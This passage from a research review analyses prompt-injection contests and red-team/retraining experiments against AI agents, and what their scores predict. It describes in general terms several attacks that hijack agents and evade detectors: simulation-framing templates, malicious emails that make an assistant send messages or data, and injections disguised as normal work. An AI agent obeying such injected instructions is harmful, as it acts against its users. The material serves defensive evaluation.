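The order of the models was also largely stable during the contest. Dziemian and colleagues argue that this reflects the models themselves more than uneven attention from attackers. Most models drew between 130 and 160 participants, and models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher success rates. Participants saw the models under random names, so reputation can't have guided their choices much. This is good reason to trust the large differences, but the order could still change with a different set of scenarios. Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable when operating a computer (a 1.1% attack success rate), while nearly every other model was most vulnerable when using tools. Jain and colleagues also found that their model rankings barely agreed from one scenario to the next.

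A model's entry date can also distort its score. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 agent challenge late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because participants already had working attacks to try. Participants can likewise try existing attacks on a successor model that enters a later contest.

Individual attacks were much less dependable than the totals. When Dziemian and colleagues reran winning attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had beaten, up to half failed. Each attack needed only one success to enter the collection, so some had probably succeeded by luck. If a developer tests a patch by replaying 44 winning attacks and 20 fail, the patch may have done nothing, because the unpatched model might also have resisted 20 of them on a second try. To find out, the developer needs to rerun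 the same attacks on the unpatched model, preferably several times each, and compare the results.

### Which attacks work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models. How often the attacks succeeded depended heavily on which model they had originally worked against.

| Attacks that had beaten | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
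|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that beat the strongest model therefore worked on many others, while attacks on a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. The 2025 agent challenge had shown the same pattern with older models, and also that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. Zou said in a talk that 15% to 50% of attacks carry over to other models. Jain and colleagues later found a similar asymmetry between GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

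Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that some attacks are stronger than others, so only the strongest beat Opus, and those also beat weaker models. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, which would make attacks look more transferable than if people had developed them separately. The figures for Opus rest on only 44 attacks, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 0% and 44% is much too large to be chance.

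Some attacks worked on other targets with hardly any changes. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A template from the 2025 agent challenge worked on 58% of the target behaviors with Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with Llama 3.3. Developers can easily block a known template, so the part of a contest score that comes from reusable templates may be the first to go out of date after a patch. Blocking the general idea behind a template is harder, and contests with fixed models can't show whether developers manage it.

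### Old attacks on a successor

Dziemian and colleagues also ran the collected attacks on two models that hadn't taken part, including Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers built the collection. They had gathered 344 of the 2,679 attacks from successful attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than from any other model, whereas Gemini 3 Pro faced no attacks that had already beaten it. Even if all 344 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, its failure rate on the remaining attacks would have been 37%. The makeup of the collection therefore explains at most eight points of the 29-point gap, and Gemini 3 Pro was better at resisting these attacks.

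The ratio of live to replayed rates is similar for three models, so it might be possible to estimate how Gemini 3 Pro would have done in the contest itself.

| Model | Success per live attempt | Success of replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | did not take part | 16% |

In the first three rows, the live rate is between a sixth and a fifth of the replayed rate. The same ratio would give Gemini 3 Pro a live rate of about 3%. However, the collection includes attacks that succeeded against the first three models live. Nobody had adjusted attacks in response to Gemini 3 Pro's replies, so its replayed rate of 16% is probably too low to compare with the others. The contest models also rank somewhat differently on replayed attacks. Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier failed more often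 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been by far the weakest against live attackers.

The results for Opus 4.5 show how badly replay can mislead. Live attackers who could study its replies broke it on 13 of 37 goals. If Anthropic had tested it using only the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen, none would have worked, and Opus would have looked immune. CAISI's test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the same problem more directly.

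Replay is even less informative because developers have access to contest data. Gray Swan gives participating labs the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones so that they can improve their defenses. A model trained on those attacks will score well when someone replays them, even if it has learned to recognize little else.

A high replay score is more informative. The organizers of the 2025 agent challenge turned 4,700 of its successful attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. With one attack per behavior, the attacks broke 20% to 60% of behaviors, depending on the model. With ten, the figure approached 100% for most models. The attacks also worked well on the two models that had not been in the contest. Months later, live attackers in the injection arena broke Gemini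 2.5 Pro on every goal. The benchmark had correctly shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro was vulnerable, but it had shown much the same for almost every model, so it didn't identify Gemini 2.5 Pro as the one that would do worst.

### Who attacked, and under what conditions

The injection arena's scores come from 272,000 attempts, but the 50 most active participants, about a tenth of the total, accounted for around 88% of the activity. For each of the four most widely applicable templates, a different person supplied all the attacks. If the inventor of the simulation template had not taken part, several models would probably have looked safer.

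The published margins of error don't reflect this. Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% for tool-using agents, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow makes sense only if the attempts are independent, and thousands of attempts by the same person aren't. Resampling the participants would give a better interval, almost certainly a much wider one, because it would show how much the score would change if a different few dozen people had taken part.

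The participants also chose to enter. Prizes and public rankings attract people who enjoy puzzles and can spare three weeks. A criminal gang may have more money and patience but little interest in publishing a clever attack, so we don't know whether the contestants were better or worse than the attackers a company will face. The arena's whole prize fund was $40,000. An attack that reliably emptied corporate accounts would be worth more than that to a thief, who therefore had a reason not to enter it.

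Two other conditions made attacks easier. The vendors' filters were switched off, and participants knew details that a real attacker would often have to find out first, such as the name of a tool or the identifier of an email. But participants also had to hide the attack from the user, which made success harder, and each controlled only one passage of text, which the agent read in a single turn.

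The SaTML data suggest that the single-turn limit matters. Chats with one attacker message succeeded about 3% of the time, compared with about 11% for chats with four to seven. Some of this difference arises because people continue chats that are going well and abandon the others. But two of the three winning attack teams deliberately began with harmless questions, and Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that single-turn tests are inadequate. The injection arena let people revise an attack and start again, so they could learn between attempts, but they could not, for example, build up an agent's trust over several emails, as a patient attacker might.

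Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so there is no sound way to correct the 0.5% for all of them. The ranking of models is less affected because every model faced the same rules, though a filter or a longer conversation may help or hurt some models more than others.

### Fresh attackers on newer models

The best test of an arena's forecasts would be to have new attackers try to break the successors of the models it tested. Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to hold a new edition every quarter, but planned to change both the scenarios and the models each time. If the success rate of attacks on a developer's model falls from 4% to 2% between editions, the new model may be more resistant or the new scenarios may be harder for attackers.

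Organizers could separate these explanations by keeping a few old scenarios and at least one old model in every edition. Suppose attackers succeed on 4% of attempts against the old model one year and 6% the next, in the same scenarios. The attackers have improved by half. If they succeed on 2% of attempts against the new model in the second year, it is three times as resistant as the old model to current attackers. Comparing the old model's 4% in the first year with the new model's 2% in the second would show only a twofold improvement.

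The two Gray Swan contests of 2025 allow a rougher check. Claude models were the most robust in the spring, and newer Claude models led again in the late-2025 arena, which used different scenarios and a different kind of goal. A reader who expected Anthropic to stay ahead would have been right. This is only one prediction about one developer, but it fits both papers' conclusion that a model's robustness is only weakly related to its general ability. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more, and those probably change less between models than the details of any particular weakness.

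New attackers can also change the scores on the old scenarios. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), tests the model on the scenarios from the 2025 injection arena. The model had a higher average success rate than every other method compared and did substantially better than the human red-teamers. The human scores were therefore well below what a stronger attacker could achieve, although Dziemian and colleagues had described them as an upper bound.

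GPT-Red also gives some evidence about successor models. According to OpenAI's announcement of the system, *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which no longer found much wrong with them. GPT-Red still succeeded at a meaningful rate against every model it trained on. Its attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones, so the later models resisted a new attacker better, but by much less than a near-perfect score on an old test would suggest. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to strengthen its own models, which may give the later ones an advantage against this attacker.

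More recent contests with human attackers have continued to find failures in every model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a challenge held from November 16 to 27, 2026, with 24 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range a year earlier was similar, at 0.5% to 8.5%, but the challenges differ, so this doesn't mean that models have stopped improving. The results do support the most cautious forecast from the earlier contests, that attackers will also break the next model.

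Changes in the attackers make trends even harder to read. Participants in Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, broke some open models within minutes and could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that developers have since made their models substantially more robust. But attacking agents also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

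Gray Swan has responded with training for beginners and larger prizes. Its Indirect Prompt Injection Black contest, which began in October 2026, offered $300,000, more than seven times the prize fund of the 2025 arena. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* lists the contest among the model's outside tests. A higher success rate in that contest could reflect the larger prizes and different attackers rather than weaker models, just as a falling rate in another contest could reflect the departure of skilled attackers rather than safer models.

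## Contests in which the defenses are updated between rounds

Few public contests update their defenses between rounds. *LLMail-Inject* did so between its two phases, so we can compare a forecast based on the first phase with what attackers did in the second. The comparison is rough because the organizers changed many things at once.

### The email task

Microsoft ran the LLMail-Inject challenge with researchers from ISTA in Austria and ETH Zurich. Each participant played an attacker who emailed a user whose AI assistant read the inbox and sent messages. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), the attacker's email had to reach the assistant, get past a defense and make the assistant take a specific action that the user hadn't requested. In some scenarios the assistant retrieved the attacker's email by default, while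 in others the attacker had to write one that the assistant would pick out of the inbox. Some scenarios also required the attacker to extract data from the user's other messages.

The organizers used four defenses, first separately and then all together as a fifth:

- *Prompt Shields* is a classifier that reads incoming text and flags likely injections.
- *TaskTracker* checks the model's internal activity for signs that an email has drawn it away from the user's task.
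- The *judge* is a language model that decides whether an email contains an attack.
- *Spotlighting* is the marking of outside text that Nasr's team also tested.

They tested each defense with two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Four scenarios, two models and five defenses made 40 targets.

Participants knew the defenses but couldn't read the assistant's replies. The winner, who competed alone, would have liked to see them and pointed out that a real attacker would practice on their own account first. In Phase 1, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, 224 teams made 370,724 submissions. Even without the replies, the top two teams each beat 36 of the 40 targets, and the next two each beat 35.

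Most teams did much worse. Of the teams that tried each defense at the hardest level, 60.0% beat the text classifier, 31.8% beat the judge and 16.6% beat all the defenses combined. The number of attempts before a first success ranged from 89 against the easier defenses to 506 against the harder ones.

### What changed for Phase 2

The second phase began on March 13, 2025. Microsoft listed these changes to the defenses:

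| Part of the system | Change for Phase 2 |
|---|---|
| Blocklist | New; designed to stop emails that had succeeded in Phase 1, and paraphrases of them |
| Input cleaning | New |
| Judge | Updated prompt |
| Prompt Shields | Latest version of the classifier |
| TaskTracker | Newer language models |
| Assistant's instructions | Reworded to discourage it from obeying emails |
| User's request | Reworded for the same purpose |

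The organizers also kept only two scenarios, which reduced the number of targets from 40 to 24, and cut the prize fund from $10,000 to $6,000. Participants made 90,916 submissions, or about 3,800 per target, compared with about 9,300 per target in Phase 1.

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) breaks down the submissions by how far each email got.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
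|---|---|---|
| The assistant retrieved the email | 97.74% | 99.88% |
| The email got past the defense | 50.62% | 48.50% |
| The assistant used its email tool | 11.11% | 6.31% |
| The attack fully succeeded | 0.814% | 0.337% |

The rate of full successes fell by almost 60%, from one in 123 submissions to one in 297. But the share of emails that got past the defense barely changed, although the organizers had updated all three detectors. The updates may still have worked, because attackers were writing new emails for the new defenses, and their improvements could have offset most of the defenders'.

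The larger drop came at the stage after the detectors. For every 100 emails that got past the defense, the assistant used its email tool about 22 times in Phase 1 and 13 times in Phase 2. The rewording of the assistant's instructions could explain this. Attackers may also have disguised their emails more heavily to fool the detectors, making the assistant less likely to follow them.

Nobody in Phase 2 beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defenses combined, which is the best result for the updated system. If those targets received an average number of attempts, about 3,800, there would have been about 13 successes at the overall Phase 2 success rate, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But participants chose their targets, and some may have given up early on the ones that looked hardest.

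### Forecasting from recorded attacks

A developer who had only the Phase 1 emails could have measured a detector's recall (the share of attacks it flags) on them and used it to forecast the detector's recall on later attacks. *LLMail-Inject* reports recall for six detectors on the attacks from each phase, so we can check how accurate such a forecast would have been.

The original text classifier flagged 60.4% of Phase 1 attacks but only 42.5% of Phase 2 attacks, so its Phase 1 recall would have been a much too optimistic forecast for Phase 2. The organizers had replaced it with a newer version by Phase 2, so participants weren't trying to beat the original. Its recall fell anyway, perhaps because emails written to fool the newer version tended to fool the original too.

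The judge's recall fell from 0.994 to 0.965, so the share of attacks it missed rose almost sixfold, from 0.6% to 3.5%. It was still one of the hardest single defenses for live attackers to beat in Phase 2, so the forecast was right about its relative strength.

Newer versions of TaskTracker caught a larger share of attacks in Phase 2 than in Phase 1. New attacks aren't necessarily harder for every detector to catch, because attackers who avoid one kind of signal may produce more of another.

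The order of the detectors held up better than their recall. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship. For n detectors, if d is the difference between a detector's two ranks, it is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

For the six detectors, the squared differences add up to 8, which gives 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77. The order stayed broadly the same, but a different detector came first. A buyer could have used the Phase 1 attacks to rule out the weakest products reasonably well, but not to find the best one.

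Six detectors are too few for much confidence in this correlation. If the second ranking were random, the correlation would still be at least 0.77 about 5% of the time (in 37 of the 720 possible orders). Some of the six are also versions of the same product, so they are less informative than six unrelated detectors would be. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every email would rank first in both phases.

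### Too many changes at once

The fall in successful attacks can't be credited to any one defense, because the organizers made at least seven changes together. Separating their effects would take at least nine versions of the system: the original, the fully updated one and, for each change, one that leaves out only that change. Each version would need enough attackers for a fair comparison, which is probably why nobody has run such a contest.

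Phase 2 also had fewer scenarios, which makes the two phases harder to compare. Its attackers faced fewer retrieval settings, and the assistant retrieved almost all of their emails. Retrieval explains little of the change in the success rate. If the assistant had retrieved emails as often in Phase 1 as in Phase 2, and nothing else had changed, the success rate would have risen only from 0.814% to about 0.83%. But the scenarios also differed in how many emails the assistant read and in what the attacker had to make it do, so two easier or harder scenarios could change the average even if every defense stayed the same.

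The attackers also differed. Some had practiced in Phase 1, which should have helped them, but the smaller prize gave them less reason to persist, and they made about two fifths as many attempts per target. It is hard to guess which effect was larger. Leaving a few Phase 1 targets unchanged would have shown this, and keeping an old model in every edition of an arena would do the same there.

The same problems affect the recall figures. Participants wrote each email for a particular target, which often used a different defense from the detector later tested on that email. An email written to get past Spotlighting might contain obvious instructions that any text classifier would flag. The recorded attacks therefore make a detector look stronger than it would against people trying to evade that detector specifically.

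*LLMail-Inject* also reports replays of the attacks on other models. They succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 32% on MetaSecAlign and 22.8% on GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure is high for old attacks on a model released after the contest. As in the arenas, replay probably understates what attackers could do after studying these models. The adaptive search attack succeeded 96% of the time on MetaSecAlign, though on a different set of tasks.

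### Players who repair their own defenses

The LLMail-Inject organizers updated their system once. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which players could rewrite their own defenses whenever they liked.

Each player has an imaginary bank account protected by a language model. The player writes an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. The model should grant access only to somebody who enters the code. An attacker, who can see neither the code nor the instructions, submits text, which the game places between the two instructions. If the model grants access, the attacker takes part of the balance. If it doesn't, the defender earns a small reward. A new defense has to accept its own code before the player can use it, so nobody can win by refusing everyone.

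The first release of the data contained 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defenses. Attack methods spread in waves over nine weeks. Players began with direct requests, moved on to a successful role-play and then adopted an unusual word that confused GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in the game. They could read every attack against their own account, and they borrowed parts of the ones that worked. A success rate measured in the early weeks would therefore have been based on a different mix of attacks from the one players faced two months later.

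Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, used a larger data release to measure what happened after players changed their defenses. The release contains 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of these, 415,644 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of those succeeded. The study follows 12,531 breaches, each being the first time that a family of similar texts made a player's model grant access.

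Players changed a breached defense within a week in only 21% of cases. Owners returned within that week after 27% of breaches, and when they did, they changed the defense 78% of the time, often within hours. A test against fixed defenses therefore described most of these accounts fairly well, because their owners had lost interest. Neglected software outside the game may be similar, although a commercial AI service usually has somebody maintaining it.

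The repairs made attacks less successful. In 218 cases, attackers used the same family of texts on an account both before and after its repair, and their success rate fell from 54% to 24%. The same attacks' success rate against other players fell only from 30% to 28%. The rate therefore fell 28 percentage points more on the repaired accounts, a difference that the attacks' general decline can't explain. In the 203 cases that allowed a more careful comparison, Chen and colleagues estimate this difference at 24.5 points, with a 95% interval from 13.3 to 36.2.

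This is good evidence that the repairs worked, though players weren't randomly assigned to make them. A defense that has just failed might do better next time by chance, but this probably explains little of the improvement, because later attacks from the same family still succeeded 55% of the time against defenses that nobody had changed.

The benefit, measured in percentage points, was larger when the later attack was more similar to the original. The estimated drop in success was 47.4 points for exact copies of the text that had caused the breach, and 16.5 points under a looser definition of similarity. But exact copies also started with a higher success rate. In the pooled data, their success rate fell from 86% to 36%, while the rate for the whole family fell from 52% to 22%. Both are relative drops of about 58%, which suggests that the repairs worked about as well on close variations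 as on the original wording.

Neither estimate covers an attacker who switches to a different method. The study doesn't measure how often the repaired defense let through texts outside the family, which could use the same trick in quite different words or a trick the player had never seen. The 24.5-point drop is the effect of a patch on the attack that prompted it, and the drop in a company's total losses could be much smaller.

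Players also took attacks from the records that helped them repair their defenses. In 45% of cases where owners returned after a breach, they attacked somebody else within a week using the family of attacks that had beaten them. Texts that attackers had first received from others made up 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the study but 23.2% of the successful ones. Only six players made their first attack with a text they had received, and most copying came from people who were already attacking often.

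An organization that publishes successful attacks to help defenders faces the same problem. Chen and colleagues suggest testing reports that describe an attack's technique without giving its full text. Such reports might slow copying but would make it harder for defenders to test a repair. People who attack and defend in the same game also have more use for a stolen attack than most customers of an email service would.

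### What a stronger defense costs its users

A Tensor Trust player loses little by making a defense strict, as long as it still accepts one code, but a company loses customers if its filter blocks ordinary requests. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) include such blocked requests in the same calculation as security. They work at Lakera, an AI security company whose public game, Gandalf, challenges people to extract a password from a language model.

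Their framework, called D-SEC, treats attackers and ordinary users separately. It measures security by the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never get through, and usefulness by the session completion rate, the share of ordinary sessions in which the defense blocks nothing. A developer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for how much users matter and looks for the defense with the highest value of

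(1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness.

Suppose one defense stops 95% of attackers but lets only 80% of ordinary sessions finish, while another stops 85% and lets 97% finish. If λ, the weight on finished sessions, is 0.2, the stricter defense scores 0.92 and the looser one 0.874. If λ is 0.5, the stricter defense scores 0.875 and the looser one 0.91. The two score equally when λ is about 0.37. A contest that scores only attacks effectively sets λ to zero, so it always favors the stricter defense, even a patch that drives users away.

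Pfister and colleagues ran a randomized version of Gandalf in October and November 2024 and recorded 279,675 prompts from 15,448 users. The game assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: general chat, summarizing text or talking about wizards. Players first had to beat a model with no defense and one with a short instruction. They then faced three stronger defenses in random order: a check for forbidden words, a second model that looked for attacks and a detailed set of instructions. The last level combined all three.

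This resembles a series of patches in which each attacker keeps the experience gained on earlier versions. Everyone who reached the final level had already beaten each of its three defenses separately, but only 2.9% beat the combination in general chat, 6.3% in summarizing and 6.4% in the wizard task. Success against the separate defenses was therefore a poor predictor of success against all of them together. Some players may have failed because they got bored and stopped trying, and the figures don't separate them from players who ran out of ideas.

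The three tasks also show how the choice of participants can reverse a ranking. Players beat fewer levels on average in the two narrower tasks, and Pfister and colleagues take this as a sign that restricting what an application does makes it safer. But players who reached the final level beat it about twice as often in the narrower tasks as in the third, probably because the harder early levels had removed more of the weak players. The final-level results alone would have made the narrower applications look less secure.

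The combination worked because its parts caught different attacks. When the researchers submitted the last prompt of each session to all three defenses, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against all three. Blocking a request when any defense flags it catches the most attacks, but it also combines their false alarms. For many values of λ, the best rule was between requiring one flag and requiring all three.

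Defenses can make a model less useful without blocking requests. Detailed security instructions made the model's ordinary answers shorter and changed their content, even when it refused nothing. Microsoft's changes to its assistant's instructions between phases could have had a similar effect on normal email tasks, which a comparison of attack success alone would not show.

Pfister and colleagues also tried a defense that reacts during the attack by closing a session after a certain number of suspicious requests. It can respond within minutes because nobody has to retrain or rewrite anything. In their analysis, closing the session at the third warning stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the separate defenses. These attackers had usually set off warnings before finding a prompt that worked.

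An invented example shows why the limit helps so much. Suppose each attempt has a 60% chance of raising a warning, a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 39% chance of failing without a warning. An attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed. If the third warning ends the session, the chance of success is 1 − (60/61)³, or about 5%. But an attacker who can open 20 such sessions has a 63% chance of succeeding in at least one of them.

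The 75% also comes from replaying recorded prompts. Gandalf's players wrote them without facing the three-warning limit, so they had no reason to avoid warnings. If a mistake could have ended the session, many would probably have practiced elsewhere or tried their most careful attack first. A live test would have to tell attackers about the limit, or let them discover it, and then count how many still got through.

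The inconvenience to users is equally uncertain. To estimate it, Pfister and colleagues wrote 60 legitimate requests that looked suspicious and combined them at random into longer sessions, but in real use false alarms probably cluster among certain users. Someone who works in IT support may ask about passwords all day and reach the third warning within a morning, while most other users never get a warning.

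## Experiments with repeated rounds of attack and retraining

The LLMail-Inject organizers updated their defenses once, and most Tensor Trust players left a broken defense as it was. Laboratory experiments run ten or more rounds in which an attacker looks for failures and the researchers retrain the defense on them. This is closer to what a developer faces, because both sides keep changing. The main weakness is that the researchers usually build both the attacker and the defense.

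### One round, step by step

A red-blue round has four steps, which Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, repeated up to 12 times to protect AI agents from prompt injection:

1. *The attacker searches for failures.* A language model writes 15 injections for each task, and a search program steers it toward the kinds of attack that have worked before.
2. *A judge labels the results.* Another model decides whether the agent pursued the attacker's goal. Any mistake it makes enters the training data.
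3. *The researchers retrain the defense.* They reward the agent for ignoring the injection and for continuing with the user's task. A quarter of the training prompts contain no attack, which discourages the agent from refusing everything.
4. *The attacker searches again*, this time against the retrained agent, and can look for a way around the repair.

The final score depends on who attacks after the last round. The attacker used in training will usually do badly, because the defense has been trained against it for many rounds. Older versions of that attacker can show whether the defense has become vulnerable again to attacks it once stopped. A held-out attacker, whose attacks the researchers did not use in training, best approximates a new attacker with different ideas.

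### Human attackers, 2019 to 2022

In the early experiments, people wrote the attacks. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, trained a classifier to recognize offensive chat messages. Over three rounds, they paid crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe, then retrained it on those messages. The workers came to rely less on swear words and more on figurative language. The retrained classifiers were considerably more robust to such attacks than earlier ones.

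Three rounds may be too few to show the full benefit. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, where the task was to judge whether one statement follows from another. Some writers tried to fool the latest model, while others wrote examples without trying to fool a model. Models trained on the first group's examples made 26% fewer errors on a separate test set compiled by experts. This is more encouraging than the theory of dynamic benchmarks, which guarantees little after the first few rounds. But the writers worked from a small set of passages, and the result is again an average rather than a worst case.

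In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured how long people needed to find a failure. Their system continued short stories, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, with or without a software tool that helped them edit the text.

| Contractors' method | Time to find a failure before adversarial training | After |
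|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text. Ziegler and colleagues claimed the improvement only for the kinds of attack they had trained on, and even with those, a contractor typically needed less than an hour to break the classifier. Still, the time needed is a more informative measure than the share of systems broken, which would have been 100% both before and after retraining.

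### Training both sides

Language models have since taken over most of the attacking, and in many experiments the attacker learns too. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a single model as both attacker and defender. This self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training the defender alone on fixed attacks, which roughly matches the 50% more examples it produced. Computing time is therefore not a serious obstacle, at least for small models.

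Keeping the attacker and defender evenly matched is hard. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternated between training an attacker model and a separate defender model. They first trained the attacker alone so that the defender wouldn't dominate, since an attacker that never succeeds has little to learn from. They also found that removing a model's safety training doesn't automatically make it a good attacker.

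Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, published one of the most complete descriptions of such a method. Attacker and defender both start from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and the defender is an agent that uses tools in seven simulated settings, such as banking, travel and shopping. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. *Prepare the attacker.* Two stronger models attack the untrained agent. The attacker learns to imitate 3,995 of their successful conversations.
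2. *Choose a task and opponents.* A quarter of the 12,705 training set-ups contain no attack. In the rest, the current attacker meets the current defender 40% of the time. An older attacker meets the current defender 25% of the time, and the current attacker meets an older defender another 25%. The remaining 10% use fixed attack templates.
3. *Play the task.* The defender works until it reads a tool result that the attacker may alter. The attacker sees the user's task, the agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts, and writes an injection. The defender continues, and the attacker may get further chances in the same task.
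4. *Score both sides.* Programs check whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal and whether it finished the user's task. The defender gets 1 for finishing safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 for obeying the attack. The attacker gets 1 for a success and 0.05 for a failed attempt in the correct format.
5. *Update the current models.* Reinforcement learning makes each model's better-scoring behavior more likely. The older models don't change.
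6. *Refresh the older opponents.* The system saves both models after every ten versions and considers replacing members of each four-model pool after every twenty. A new member stays on probation until it has at least 32 scored games in each setting. After that, models with higher average scores are more likely to stay.
7. *Copy stronger agents.* When steps 2 to 6 have finished, the saved attackers attack two larger models. The best-scoring defender then learns to imitate 5,760 runs in which those models finished the task safely. Zhang and colleagues freeze the result and test it.

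### One defense against several attackers

Zhang and colleagues tested CoER against attackers that were more or less closely related to the training process. They kept InjecAgent, a set of prewritten injections, out of training. AgentLAB's attack goals were also absent from training, and GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks for them and could revise each failed attack once. The figures are the share of cases in which the attack succeeded.

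| Attacker in the test | Untrained agent | After co-training (steps 1–6) | After copying stronger agents (step 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoER's own attacker | 41.3% | 25.8% | 0.2% |
| InjecAgent, harder version | 22.7% | 17.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 on AgentLAB | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

Co-training helped at least as much against GPT-5.4 as against CoER's own attacker, which is good evidence that the agent had learned something general. The last step helped mainly against CoER's own attacker. It removed 99% of that attacker's remaining successes but only 11% of GPT-5.4's, which fell from 150 cases to 134. A reader who saw only the 0.2% success rate for CoER's own attacker would expect GPT-5.4 to succeed in about two of 949 cases.

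Much of the improvement in the last step also comes from copying models that were already robust. CoER's attacker succeeded against one of the two, GLM-5.2, only 0.4% of the time. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time against an agent trained without co-training to copy the larger models' responses to fixed attacks, compared with 25.8% for co-training alone. Starting from the co-trained agent and adding the saved attackers' injections lowered the rate to about 0.25%, so co-training did contribute.

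Zhang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the finished defender, and the attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6%. This is weaker evidence of security than it appears, because the attacker started with a success rate of 0.36%, which gave it very few successes to learn from, and it shared a base model with the defender. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses this one misses.

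The gap is smaller for CODEL. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on test tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark it trained on. Attacks from two adaptive suites it had not trained on, AutoDojo and ASPI, succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. These rates are two to three times as high, but still lower than for any of the other three defenses in the comparison.

Changing the style of an attack can be enough to defeat a defense. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the malicious request looked like part of the normal work and took effect several steps later. They kept the goal, target tool and injection position the same. The attacks' success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against MetaSecAlign, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a filter that checks an agent's actions.

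OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from its red-teaming model. According to *GPT-Red*, none of the human attacks from the 2025 injection arena still worked on GPT-5.6, and new attacks by the red-teaming model in the same scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. OpenAI also kept some kinds of task and the stronger half of the red-teaming model's attacks out of training. In tests on these, attacks succeeded between 11% and just under 50% of the time. These rates are high partly because OpenAI deliberately chose attacks that had often worked, so they don't estimate everyday risk.

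### Overfitting and forgetting

Yang and colleagues measured overfitting directly by training one agent on AgentDojo's standard attacks, which stayed the same in every round. The attacks' success rate in training fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and later reached zero, but it was still 9.7% on test tasks. For the agent trained against a changing attacker, the final success rate was higher in training, at 3.2%, but lower on test tasks, at 4.2%.

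An attacker that keeps changing can still get stuck. CODEL's search program keeps its counts from earlier rounds, even though the defender has since changed. A type of attack that succeeded ten times and then failed ten times still has a 50% success rate, so the program may keep returning to it. Training also ends early if the attacker's success rate stays below 5% for five rounds. This saves computing time, but the low rate could mean either that the defense is strong or that the attacker has stopped finding new attacks.

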